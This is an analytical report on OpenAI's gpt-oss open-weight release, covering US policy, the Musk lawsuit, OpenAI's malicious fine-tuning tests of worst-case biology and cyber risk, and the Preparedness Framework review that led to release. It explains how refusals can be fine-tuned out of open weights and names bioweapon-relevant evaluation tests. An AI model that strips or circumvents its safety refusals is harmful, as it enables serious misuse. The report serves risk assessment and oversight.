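The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The section headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI", reproduced in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents, listed the practical benefits of open models for start-ups, academics and organisations with sensitive data. The administration also argued that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research, and that America needed leading open models "founded on American values".

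The plan left the decision to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer" and promised only a supportive environment. Its measures were mainly for people who use open models or have little computing power. The government would help create a financial market for computing so that start-ups and academics would not need long contracts with large cloud companies. It would also give researchers more access to private companies' models and data. The NTIA, which a year earlier had weighed whether to restrict open weights, would help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. OpenAI would gain little directly from these measures, and the plan did not require it to publish anything.

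Policy therefore changed less from 2024 than tone did. Both documents allowed developers to publish open models, and the NTIA had also listed the benefits of these models, including privacy and a less concentrated market. But the NTIA had accepted them provisionally while it looked for evidence of danger, whereas the plan presented them as a national asset. The plan called for work on biosecurity and on evaluating advanced models for national security risks, but its section on open models set no level of danger at which the government would restrict them.

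### "Democratic AI" at the launch

On the day it released gpt-oss, OpenAI also published *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), a post for a political audience. The post argued that the country with the most widely adopted models shapes the standards that others follow, and described AI models as "a form of soft power". It said that offering gpt-oss to governments would support building AI around the world on "US-led rails" and give "swing states", countries that might choose either American or rival technology, an incentive to build on "democratic AI and not autocratic AI". Fortune (2025) reported that Altman likewise said he was excited for the world to build on an open set of AI tools "created in the United States, based on democratic values".

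Published weights are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own definition of democratic AI. Lehane's submission listed three principles: free competition, freedom for users who follow common safety standards, and preventing governments from using AI to control their citizens or coerce other states. OpenAI could close a secret police force's API account, but it could not stop the same force from using gpt-oss to identify dissidents. "Democratic" can describe where and how OpenAI built the model, but not how a government later uses it.

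The claim about soft power is more convincing. Developers who build tools around an American model will find its successors easier to adopt, and OpenAI compared this effect to the spread of the Linux operating system. But a country that has downloaded the weights can keep using them if its relations with the United States deteriorate, so America gains less leverage from an open model than from an API. That is one reason a foreign government might prefer the open model. OpenAI recommended gpt-oss for places where data cannot leave the country.

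Most of these arguments predate gpt-oss. In his opening statement to the Senate in 2023, Altman said that powerful AI must be developed "with democratic values in mind" and that this made American leadership critical, though he was asking for regulation at the time. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI wrote that "the best American AI ecosystem will include both" open weights and API access, which is nearly the same as the "false choice" argument of 2025. OpenAI mentioned "countries of concern" in that comment only when warning that advanced capabilities would eventually spread widely.

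A year after OpenAI's 2024 comment, Lehane argued that publishing American weights would help stop other countries from relying on Chinese ones, a point OpenAI had not made in the comment. He combined OpenAI's existing support for open models with its existing claims about democratic values to make an argument about foreign policy. These documents do not show whether OpenAI first made this connection before or after Trump returned to office, so it may not have adopted the argument to please him.

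### Musk v. Altman

OpenAI also faced pressure from Musk, who sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and OpenAI had broken their commitment to keep the laboratory a non-profit. He sought an order to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure and $150 billion in damages for a charitable trust (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk also claimed that the founders had promised to share their technology and that OpenAI had closed it for profit. OpenAI responded by citing the founders' emails, especially the 2016 exchange in which Musk agreed that OpenAI did not have to share its science.

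The exchange makes it hard for Musk to claim that his co-founders misled him about openness. It is a weaker answer to anyone else, because the public had not seen the email, although OpenAI had not promised in its founding announcement to release every model.

The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. After three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The law gave Musk three years to sue, and the jury found he had known about OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026).

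The jury did not decide whether OpenAI owed anyone open models or whether it had broken a promise to remain a charity. Michigan Public (2026) counted the latter among the questions at the heart of the case that the jury had "sidestepped". Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the date by which Musk should have sued was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.

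Even a ruling on the merits would have settled little about openness. According to Goldman, the court had to consider whether the founders' communications had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had violated it by ending the non-profit board's sole control of the for-profit arm, and whether they had unjustly enriched themselves. None of these questions concerns the release of model weights. A charity can keep its models private, and Meta gave Llama away while operating for profit. The damages and restructuring that Musk wanted would not have obliged OpenAI to publish anything either.

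The pending lawsuit may have influenced the release of gpt-oss, although the verdict came nine months later. In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to defend itself in court against the charge that it had abandoned its mission, and a free model would have made that charge sound less plausible to the public. OpenAI didn't mention the lawsuit in *Open weights and AI for all*, but it would have been unlikely to disclose such a motive. The release would have been of little use in court, because it could not undo the restructuring or change the date on which Musk had learned of it.

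### Cause, permission and presentation

Politics could have led OpenAI to release a model it would otherwise have withheld, or allowed it to release one it already wanted to. OpenAI could also have used political language to present a decision it had made for other reasons. The dates help distinguish these possibilities.

| Date | Who acted | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | OpenAI | Altman proposes licences for the most capable models |
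| 30 July 2024 | US government | The NTIA advises against restricting open weights for now |
| 31 January 2025 | OpenAI | Altman says the company needs a different open-source strategy |
| 13 March 2025 | OpenAI | Lehane's submission for the Action Plan |
| 31 March 2025 | OpenAI | Announcement of an open-weight model |
| 11 July 2025 | OpenAI | Postponement of a release due the following week |
| 23 July 2025 | US government | The AI Action Plan encourages open models |
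| 5 August 2025 | OpenAI | Release of gpt-oss |

The Action Plan cannot have caused the March announcement, which came 114 days earlier. It probably did not determine the release date either, because gpt-oss would have appeared about a week before the plan if OpenAI had kept to its July schedule. OpenAI wrote in its launch post that its open models were "designed to meet that moment", but it had been ready to publish them before the plan came out.

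OpenAI may still have anticipated the policy. By March it knew that the administration wanted American AI to dominate and disliked regulation, and its large Washington office could have heard more in private. But Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the support for open models unexpected, because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared, and Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) also called it a surprise. If observers could not predict the policy in July, OpenAI would have taken a risk by relying on it in March.

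OpenAI might also have influenced the government. It urged the government to support open models in March, and in July the government did so for similar reasons. But OpenAI's comment was one of more than 10,000, and officials could have learned about DeepSeek from the news without OpenAI's help. The similar reasons show that OpenAI and the administration agreed, but they don't show that either persuaded the other.

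Politics affected how OpenAI presented the release. *Open weights and AI for all* praised the Action Plan, quoted the March submission and described the models as aligned with "US policy priorities". The reasons it gave may still have been sincere, but OpenAI's commercial interests were hard to separate from its account of the national interest. In the submission, Lehane had described the world outside China and its allies as a "Total Addressable Market", a business term for all the customers a company could sell to. If a foreign ministry chose gpt-oss over Qwen, that would count as a success for American influence and give OpenAI a possible future customer.

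Permission is harder to assess because OpenAI never legally needed it. Neither the NTIA nor the Action Plan required developers to ask before publishing weights. The plan did lower the political risk, since an official who accused OpenAI of giving American technology to China would now have been criticising White House policy. But OpenAI had been prepared to take that risk without the plan in mid-July, so it cannot have considered the risk too great.

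The licensing scheme Altman proposed in 2023 would have made a larger difference. He had said that models able to help create novel biological agents should fall under the control of a licensing agency. An outside body could then have tested gpt-oss for that ability and blocked its release. Because no such agency existed in 2025, OpenAI itself chose the tests, set the danger level that would stop the release, and decided whether the model had reached it.

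## How OpenAI tested the worst an attacker could make of gpt-oss

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse requests for help with serious harm, but anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. Before the release, OpenAI therefore used what it called malicious fine-tuning to alter the larger model much as it thought a capable attacker would. It then measured what the altered model could do in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiments. All five researchers worked at OpenAI, so the company chose which kind of attacker to imitate, the tests and the rival models to compare against, for a product it wanted to release.

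### Why tests of the released version fall short

When Google released its Gemma models and Meta its Llama 3 models, they estimated possible harm by reporting how often the models refused unsafe requests. That rate describes a model as released and is a poor guide to what it can do after someone else has trained it further. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes the more general problem that people can modify open models arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly.

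One of OpenAI's biology tests consists of long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored about 0% because it refused to answer. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further, it scored above the roughly 20% that OpenAI estimated for human experts. Someone who saw only the first score might have concluded that the model knew no dangerous biology.

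Removing refusals takes some skill, but only one person has to do it. Wallace and colleagues point out that people had already posted "uncensored" versions of several open models. A beginner can download one of those as easily as the original. Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove, without much success. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo the existing techniques within several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer, each step being one small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples.

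OpenAI had accepted this argument before it built gpt-oss. In the model card, it quoted its own earlier statement that a rigorous assessment should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". With GPT-2, it had left most such work to outside partners, who studied few modified versions.

### The attacker OpenAI assumed

For its experiments, OpenAI assumed an attacker who knows machine learning well, has good software for training models and can collect specialised data on harmful subjects. The attacker also has a large computing budget, for example seven figures in US dollars, but cannot train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, because anyone who could would have little use for OpenAI's weights.

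The budget is hard to reconcile with the last assumption. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour, the 2.1 million hours OpenAI spent training the larger model would cost $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. An attacker near the top of the assumed range could therefore pay for the final training run. A lack of know-how and data, and the cost of failed attempts before a successful run, would more likely stop such an attacker.

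OpenAI was better equipped than most attackers would be, because it used the training software it had developed for its commercial reasoning models and biology data it had never published. The experiments were therefore a demanding test of what an attacker with the assumed budget could do. But OpenAI excluded anyone with greater resources from the scenario, even if they meant no harm. METR gave the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights for others to build on.

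OpenAI used reinforcement learning for most of the experiments. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, a program grades the attempts, and behaviour that earns good grades becomes more likely. OpenAI started from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b that had already had a great deal of this training, so Wallace and colleagues expected no dramatic change in its general ability and aimed for gains in a few dangerous subjects. They concentrated on the larger of the two gpt-oss models because it was more capable.

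OpenAI first made the model stop refusing unsafe requests, bringing its refusal rate down to nearly 0%. The model could keep its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, so an attacker could remove the refusals without making the model noticeably less able.

OpenAI did not try to maximise a third ability covered by its Preparedness Framework, helping to improve AI systems. Wallace and colleagues wrote that gpt-oss's capability in this area was not close to High, the level at which a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. They also thought that a small amount of extra training would make little difference, since OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss on many software and research tasks. This argument is reasonable, but OpenAI did not test it by fine-tuning the model for AI research.

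### Training for biology

For biology, OpenAI trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, because browsing had substantially raised scores on biological-risk tests in its earlier work. OpenAI also used published biology and chemistry questions, and private material partly developed with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. In early experiments, the model was furthest below expert level at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so OpenAI made more training material for that skill.

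A novice could hardly have assembled all this. Wallace and colleagues treated the result as an upper estimate of the help a novice could get, which would be right if novices had to do the training themselves. But if a specialist does the training and shares the weights, a novice gets the same help without needing the expertise.

Wallace and colleagues reported that most of the improvement came from removing the refusals and adding the browsing tool, and less from the specialised biology training. An attacker could therefore get much of the improvement without a large collection of expert data. OpenAI assumed a rich, skilled attacker, but the result may be nearly as relevant to a much poorer one.

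OpenAI also tried giving the model more computing time per question by having it answer several times independently and taking the most common answer. This did not raise the scores. Voting helps when a model is usually right and makes occasional errors, but not when most of its answers share the same mistake.

### The four main biology tests

OpenAI tested the model with four sets of questions about steps at which real attempts to make a pathogen tend to fail, because it could not ethically have asked volunteers to make one with the model's help. It compared the model's answers with those of scientists where it could.

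Gryphon Free Response contains the long questions that the released model refused to answer. They cover five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release, and another language model grades the answers against a detailed marking scheme. Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting is a multiple-choice test of things people in a field know but seldom write down. Answering a question may require having tried the procedure or knowing the people who did.

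ProtocolQA consists of 108 questions about published laboratory procedures. Each question introduces a serious mistake into a procedure and describes the disappointing result, and the model must explain how to fix the procedure. OpenAI turned the original multiple-choice questions into open ones, which are harder because the model cannot answer by elimination. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience took the test for comparison.

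For a new benchmark, TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists to write down procedures they had used themselves that were not available online, and then to describe what would happen if somebody carried out a step badly. A model could not have memorised these answers from the web or found them by browsing. Experts checked one another's work, which left 52 procedures with three questions each. To compare models with people, OpenAI took one question from each procedure and had 12 scientists answer them.

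| Test | Expert baseline | Altered gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | About 20% | Higher | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | 80% for the experts' most common answers, 63% for a strong individual | Between the two | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | 54% for a strong individual, 42% for the median | Lower than both | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
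| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% for a strong individual | Lower | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |

A "strong individual" here is someone at the 80th percentile of the experts tested. Wallace and colleagues describe the 54% on ProtocolQA as a strong individual's score, but OpenAI calls it a consensus figure in the model card. The open rivals were DeepSeek R1-0528 (an updated version of R1), Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

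Whether a model "beats the experts" can depend on the baseline. On tacit knowledge, the altered gpt-oss did better than a strong scientist working alone but worse than a group of scientists who pooled their answers. A lone attacker might gain from the model, while a team of specialists would gain less. The TroubleshootingBench baseline also depends on few people, because it is the 80th percentile of 12 scores, which is near the third highest.

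The one-point lead over o3 is too small to mean much. OpenAI's model card still listed o3 as the best model on tacit knowledge. OpenAI tested the released version of gpt-oss for the card, while Wallace and colleagues tested the nearly finished one, so the scores are not exactly comparable. On the two tests of repairing laboratory procedures, o3 was ahead and every model scored below the strong experts. These results are the most reassuring, because repairing a failed experiment is the skill a novice would find hardest to learn from a textbook.

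OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a non-public version of o3 that did not refuse requests. It chose this version as an upper estimate of what attackers could get out of the public o3 by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into parts that looked harmless. The comparison is more useful for judging how capable gpt-oss is than for judging what the release gave attackers, who can strip the safeguards only from the open model.

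### SecureBio's tests and the rivals that arrived late

OpenAI worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies the risks of biotechnology, on four further tests. They covered knowledge of particular pathogens, basic methods in molecular biology, problems in virology experiments, and expertise that only a few biologists have. Since gpt-oss cannot process images, OpenAI used only the 101 virology questions that did not need them.

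On average, the altered model performed about as well as o3. It scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. DeepSeek's model had no browsing tool, so OpenAI used Perplexity's Deep Research, a commercial search product it believed was built on R1. Some of the gap may reflect Perplexity's software rather than DeepSeek's model.

SecureBio also gave the altered model long design tasks and had people probe it by hand. According to OpenAI's model card, SecureBio found it generally better than R1-0528 but below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". This is a little less favourable to gpt-oss than the average of the four tests, but it may matter more in practice, because one bad answer in the middle of a long plan can make the whole plan fail.

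Human experts averaged only 22% on the original virology test, which included images. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a later OpenAI model a score of about 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test, although neither that model nor gpt-oss can physically carry out an experiment.

Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, both from Chinese companies, came out in the final weeks before gpt-oss was released, after SecureBio had finished its analysis. OpenAI had mainly been comparing gpt-oss with R1-0528, and it added the two new models partway through its own tests. It then concluded that they had improved enough that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in dangerous biology. Including them lowered the measured marginal risk of gpt-oss, which had a small but fairly consistent lead over R1-0528.

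The TroubleshootingBench results do not fit this conclusion well. Both the altered and the original gpt-oss scored higher than all three open rivals, by more than chance could easily explain. Fine-tuning cannot account for the lead because the original model had it too. This was also the test on which memorised or downloaded answers could help least. OpenAI was right that another open model came close on most of its tests, but gpt-oss may still have gone beyond other open models in the skill that TroubleshootingBench was designed to measure. It still scored below the 36.4% mark for experts.

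### Training and tests for cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, which security specialists solve in competitions and for practice. The organisers hide a piece of text, the flag, behind a deliberate weakness. A contestant might find that a web form passes whatever a visitor types straight to a database, and use this to make the database reveal the flag. Finding the flag proves that the attack worked, so a computer can grade the attempt.

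OpenAI trained the model on 264 challenges at high-school and college level, plus some that it had not sorted by difficulty. The model could type commands on an isolated computer with standard security tools and could search the web. OpenAI blocked websites containing the solutions and found no cases of cheating. It used a separate public set of challenges to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test so that the model could not practise on them.

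The training made little difference. The altered model did slightly better than the original on the professional challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error. In the model card, OpenAI reported that the altered model scored 3 percentage points below o3.

The two methods that had helped most in biology barely helped in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss had never refused a task in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The model did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. It mostly failed because it waited too long for slow commands, used its tools clumsily, or abandoned a promising approach and guessed.

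OpenAI also fine-tuned the model on successful solutions by a precursor of o3, and tried having it propose several next moves and then select one. Neither raised the score by more than four points or brought gpt-oss up to o3's level. These weaknesses are in general skills such as planning, so better security exercises might not have helped either. The whole industry was working to improve those skills, and an attacker could use the improvements.

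A harder test used five simulated computer networks, four of them easy and one of medium difficulty. The model had to plan an attack, exploit several weaknesses in turn and reach a target. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues wrote that models had some success with hints, but OpenAI wrote in the model card that no model solved any network even then. The difference may come from the versions tested or how many tries OpenAI counted.

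A score of 0% gives little information about how close a model came to succeeding, because a model that fails at the last step of an attack scores the same as one that fails at the first. OpenAI could conclude from these scores that gpt-oss was unable to attack even these simple networks on its own, but could not tell whether the fine-tuning had brought the model any closer to succeeding.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, not with DeepSeek, Kimi or Qwen, so its finding that gpt-oss adds a small marginal risk over other open models is based on the biology results. For cybersecurity it relied on absolute ability, and judged every model it had tested to be well below the High level. It had no scores from human professionals but expected that a professional could solve all five networks and most of the challenges.

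### How much repeated tries could help

An attacker can try more than once, and OpenAI allowed for this in its scores by counting a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 tries succeeded. Wallace and colleagues then estimated that the model would need 367 tries to solve 75% of the professional challenges.

An attacker who is unlikely to succeed on any one try can become very likely to succeed by trying many times. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a task on each independent try. The chance that it fails 12 times in a row is 0.99^12, or about 89%, so the chance of at least one success is about 11%. After 367 tries, that chance rises to about 97%.

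An average over many tasks rises more slowly because the tasks are not equally difficult. If the model solves one of ten tasks with a probability of 10% per try and can never solve the other nine, its average for a single try is again 1%. After 12 tries it has probably solved that task, and the average is about 7%. After 367 tries it has almost certainly solved it, but the average can't rise above 10% because the other nine remain unsolved.

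Wallace and colleagues allowed for this slower rise with the following formula, in which k is the number of tries and p is the chance of success per try:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

When α is 1, the formula describes independent tries. A lower α makes each further try count for less. If α were 0.5, 367 tries would count as about 19 independent ones, roughly the square root of 367.

They called the estimate naive, and it could be wrong in either direction. The formula assumes that the score approaches 100% with enough attempts, but if some challenges are beyond the model, as in the invented example, it may never reach 75%. The formula also assumes that the model starts afresh each time, while a human attacker could study the failures and give it better instructions. OpenAI made 16 attempts at each challenge for the model card. If it fitted the curve to a similar number, 367 attempts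 is more than twenty times as many as the data cover.

How much 367 tries matter in practice depends on where an attacker makes them. Someone looking for flaws in a copy of open-source software can run the model all night without anyone noticing, while someone attacking a company's live servers would probably set off alarms long before the three-hundredth failure. Wallace and colleagues make the same distinction, which suggests that gpt-oss would be more useful for finding weaknesses privately than for breaking into a defended network.

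### Whether less biology in the training data helps

OpenAI had also tried to make the weights less dangerous. It filtered the data for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, and cut several collections of biology-related text by about half. Even an attacker who removes all of a model's refusals can't extract information the model never learned.

To see whether reducing gpt-oss's biology data had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which did about as well on general tests but whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. They removed o4-mini's refusals too and expected it to do better in biology, but it did not. They concluded that reducing the data had brought no "easy wins", and added that attackers might therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology.

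O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, got a much more encouraging result from a different experiment. They trained several models from scratch with the same design and amount of text, changing only which documents the models saw. Each had 6.9 billion weights, about a third as many as gpt-oss-20b. Their stronger filter removed all documents containing at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. Their weaker filter used a small language model in the last stage of training to check the flagged documents and return the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

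The filtered models did poorly on questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons, and O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss in unrelated abilities. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after pre-training.

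The two results could both be right. In OpenAI's comparison, several biology collections were cut by about half, and a model that has read a fact in 50 documents may know it almost as well as one that has read it in 100. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly every relevant document. Their comparison was also better controlled, because their models differed only in the data. OpenAI compared two finished products, so any difference in design or later training could have hidden an effect of the biology data.

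The tests differed as well. O'Brien and colleagues mainly used multiple-choice questions to measure recall in fairly small models. Solving a laboratory problem also takes reasoning, which a much larger model trained on trillions of tokens can learn from chemistry, medicine and ordinary biology. Removing hazardous documents would weaken this reasoning less than it weakens recall.

Browsing may matter more than any of this. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example as search results. None of the defences they tried withstood an attack that combined such information with fine-tuning. OpenAI's altered gpt-oss could search the web, so it could have looked up much of what the filter had removed from its training data.

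Neither experiment shows how well filtering would hold up against the attacker OpenAI had in mind. The *Deep Ignorance* attacks used 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the 550 billion used to train the models, and somebody with a seven-figure budget could afford to train on far more. OpenAI did not try this on gpt-oss either. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that putting back the documents they had filtered out might improve the model more than their fine-tuning had.

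### Limits of the tests

That missing experiment and two other shortcuts may make gpt-oss look safer than it is. OpenAI's training sets were small and incomplete. The security exercises, for example, included plenty of cryptography but no newly discovered flaws in real software. The tools were also simple. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models did better when software tracked their progress and passed parts of a job to other models. An attacker with more data or better tools could get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did.

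Because the tests use mostly harmless questions as stand-ins, they can overstate or understate the danger. A model may explain how to rescue a failed experiment but be of little use to a novice who cannot handle the equipment. It may also be good at some harmful task that no question covers. Removing this uncertainty would take a trial in which novices did harmless laboratory work with and without the model, rather than more questions of the same kind.

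The margins of error were several percentage points wide on some tests. This doesn't bias the scores, but it makes a real difference of three or four points easier to mistake for chance. The noise affects the conclusion because OpenAI was hoping to find no important difference between gpt-oss and other open models.

OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, and it ran those three without browsing on its own four biology tests. They would probably have scored higher with the same treatment. The comparison therefore makes gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous than it was, which strengthens OpenAI's claim that the marginal risk was small but has no bearing on absolute risk. Wallace and colleagues warned that developers should watch both kinds of risk, because the gradual drift the OECD described could carry open models to the High level.

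They also left out differences that test scores do not capture, such as how easy a model is to run or fine-tune. gpt-oss runs on far less hardware than Kimi K2, which matters to attackers as much as to honest users. An attacker who could not afford to run the larger rival models privately would gain more from the release than the similar scores imply.

Wallace and colleagues published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* on 5 August 2025, the day gpt-oss was released. They ended the abstract by stating that the results had "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they instead ended it by saying that the results led them to believe that the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss "is limited". Other researchers can check the newer claim by repeating the experiments on the public weights, but they can't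 confirm the earlier one with a benchmark because it concerns what happened inside OpenAI.

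## How the test results were reviewed and turned into a decision to release

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss for dangerous abilities, but they left the final judgement of whether it was safe to publish to the procedure in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in which test scores are only part of the evidence. OpenAI asked outside specialists to criticise the experiments before it finished them. It did not publish the scores at which it would have judged gpt-oss too dangerous to release.

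### What the Preparedness Framework required

OpenAI published the version of the framework that applied to gpt-oss on 15 April 2025, about two weeks after it announced the model. By August 2026 it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model has High capability in biology if it meaningfully helps people with only a basic technical background create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, so the baseline doesn't change when other companies publish capable models. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can carry out entire attacks on reasonably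 well-defended targets by itself.

Disinformation, the main subject of the research on GPT-2, could not have led OpenAI to rate gpt-oss High. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that it would address persuasion through product rules and misuse investigations. Those investigations depend on seeing what users do, and OpenAI cannot see how people use a downloaded model.

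Publishing a model's weights is one of the changes that bring it under the framework, and OpenAI must then include fine-tuning in its tests. Staff first run automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chooses beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached High. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and either decides whether the model has reached High or asks for deeper research. If the model has reached High, staff describe the planned safeguards in a separate report, and the group judges whether they are good enough.

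The Safety Advisory Group only gives advice. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints its members for one-year terms. The same person makes the final decision and can act without the group, which cannot block a decision by delaying. The board of directors can reverse the decision. For gpt-oss, the group concluded that the model did not reach the High capability level in biology or cybersecurity, even after fine-tuning with OpenAI's own training software. OpenAI reported this finding in the model card but did not name the person who approved the release.

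### Which answers would have blocked the release

In the model card, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High capability and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. It answered no to both questions but did not say what it would have done if either answer had been yes.

Under the framework, OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It lists three ways to protect such a model from malicious users: making it reliably refuse harmful requests, monitoring use and stopping abusers, or giving access only to trusted people. OpenAI offered the gpt-oss weights to everyone, and an attacker who has them can remove the refusals and run the model without monitoring. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data also counts as a safeguard. It is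 the only kind on OpenAI's list that stays in the published weights, but OpenAI's comparison with o4-mini had found no benefit from reducing the biology data.

The framework also requires strict limits on who inside the company can access a High model. A public download would make those limits pointless, so a High finding would have blocked gpt-oss in the form OpenAI had planned. It might not have ruled out every release of weights, because OpenAI lists "releasing weights" among the kinds of access it could vary by user. For example, OpenAI could have given the weights to a few universities under contract, much as it had shared the full GPT-2 with research partners.

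OpenAI had no rule for what to do if gpt-oss significantly advanced open models while staying below the High threshold. OpenAI wrote that it "chose to investigate" whether the model would do so because it planned to release the weights. Finding a significant advance would have been embarrassing and might have persuaded the company to wait, but the framework would still have allowed the release.

### What METR could review

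OpenAI sent its plans for malicious fine-tuning to METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, who studies how AI models exploit flaws in software. METR published its account of the review on 23 October 2025, eleven weeks after the release.

OpenAI limited recommendations to additional tests and better ways to bring out the model's dangerous abilities. Each recommendation had to be relevant to catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. An earlier version of the instructions had also invited advice on reducing the risk. METR did not assess the model's abilities as a whole or judge whether publishing the weights was wise, so its review cannot count as an endorsement of the release.

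METR made its recommendations before OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss. OpenAI had given the reviewers an early draft of the paper, a description of the training tasks and records of tests on a different model, o4-mini, after malicious fine-tuning. It had also answered questions in a one-hour meeting. OpenAI then ran the gpt-oss experiments in light of the advice. This order meant the reviewers could still change the experiments but could not check the gpt-oss results before OpenAI acted on them. METR read the published paper afterwards.

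METR made 17 recommendations and rated six of them as highly urgent:

- check that ProtocolQA, the test of repairing faulty laboratory procedures, gave reliable scores
- fine-tune the model on biology data that resembled ProtocolQA more closely
- show how scores in biology and cybersecurity rise when the model gets more computing time or more tries
- state what computing power, expertise and data an attacker with few resources would have
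- separate failures caused by refusals from failures caused by lack of ability
- publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High, and justify including ProtocolQA

OpenAI acted on some of this advice. It found that an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated the models' performance, so it corrected the test and retested all the models. It also added training data in which gpt-oss had to find errors that o3 had planted in laboratory procedures. It added a similar test with unpublished procedures in response to the reviewers' concerns about ProtocolQA.

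According to METR, OpenAI counted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to 8. METR counted five of its six urgent recommendations as implemented and the sixth, about criteria for High, as only partly addressed. In the model card, OpenAI reported acting on 11 of 22 recommendations from all reviewers combined, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR wrote that the approval process had not changed its conclusions, but that it had made one material edit. Its discussion of OpenAI's criteria for High had originally mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI considers drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the passage. Readers can therefore see that METR was dissatisfied with the criteria, but not how OpenAI's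 description of them changed before publication.

### Thresholds that OpenAI kept private

METR's main remaining concern was that nobody outside OpenAI could tell which test results would count as High capability. OpenAI had published the scores of gpt-oss and human experts, but it had not said which expert scores a model would have to beat, or on how many tests.

ProtocolQA mattered so much because OpenAI had classified o3 as below High even though o3 beat the expert score on three of the company's four standard biology tests. The table compares the scores of humans, o3 and the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss on these tests.

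| Test | Published human scores | o3 and altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | About 20% for experts | Both higher |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% on average | Both higher |
| Tacit knowledge | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the most common answers | Both between the two |
| ProtocolQA | 42% for the median expert, 54% for the higher baseline | Both lower than either |

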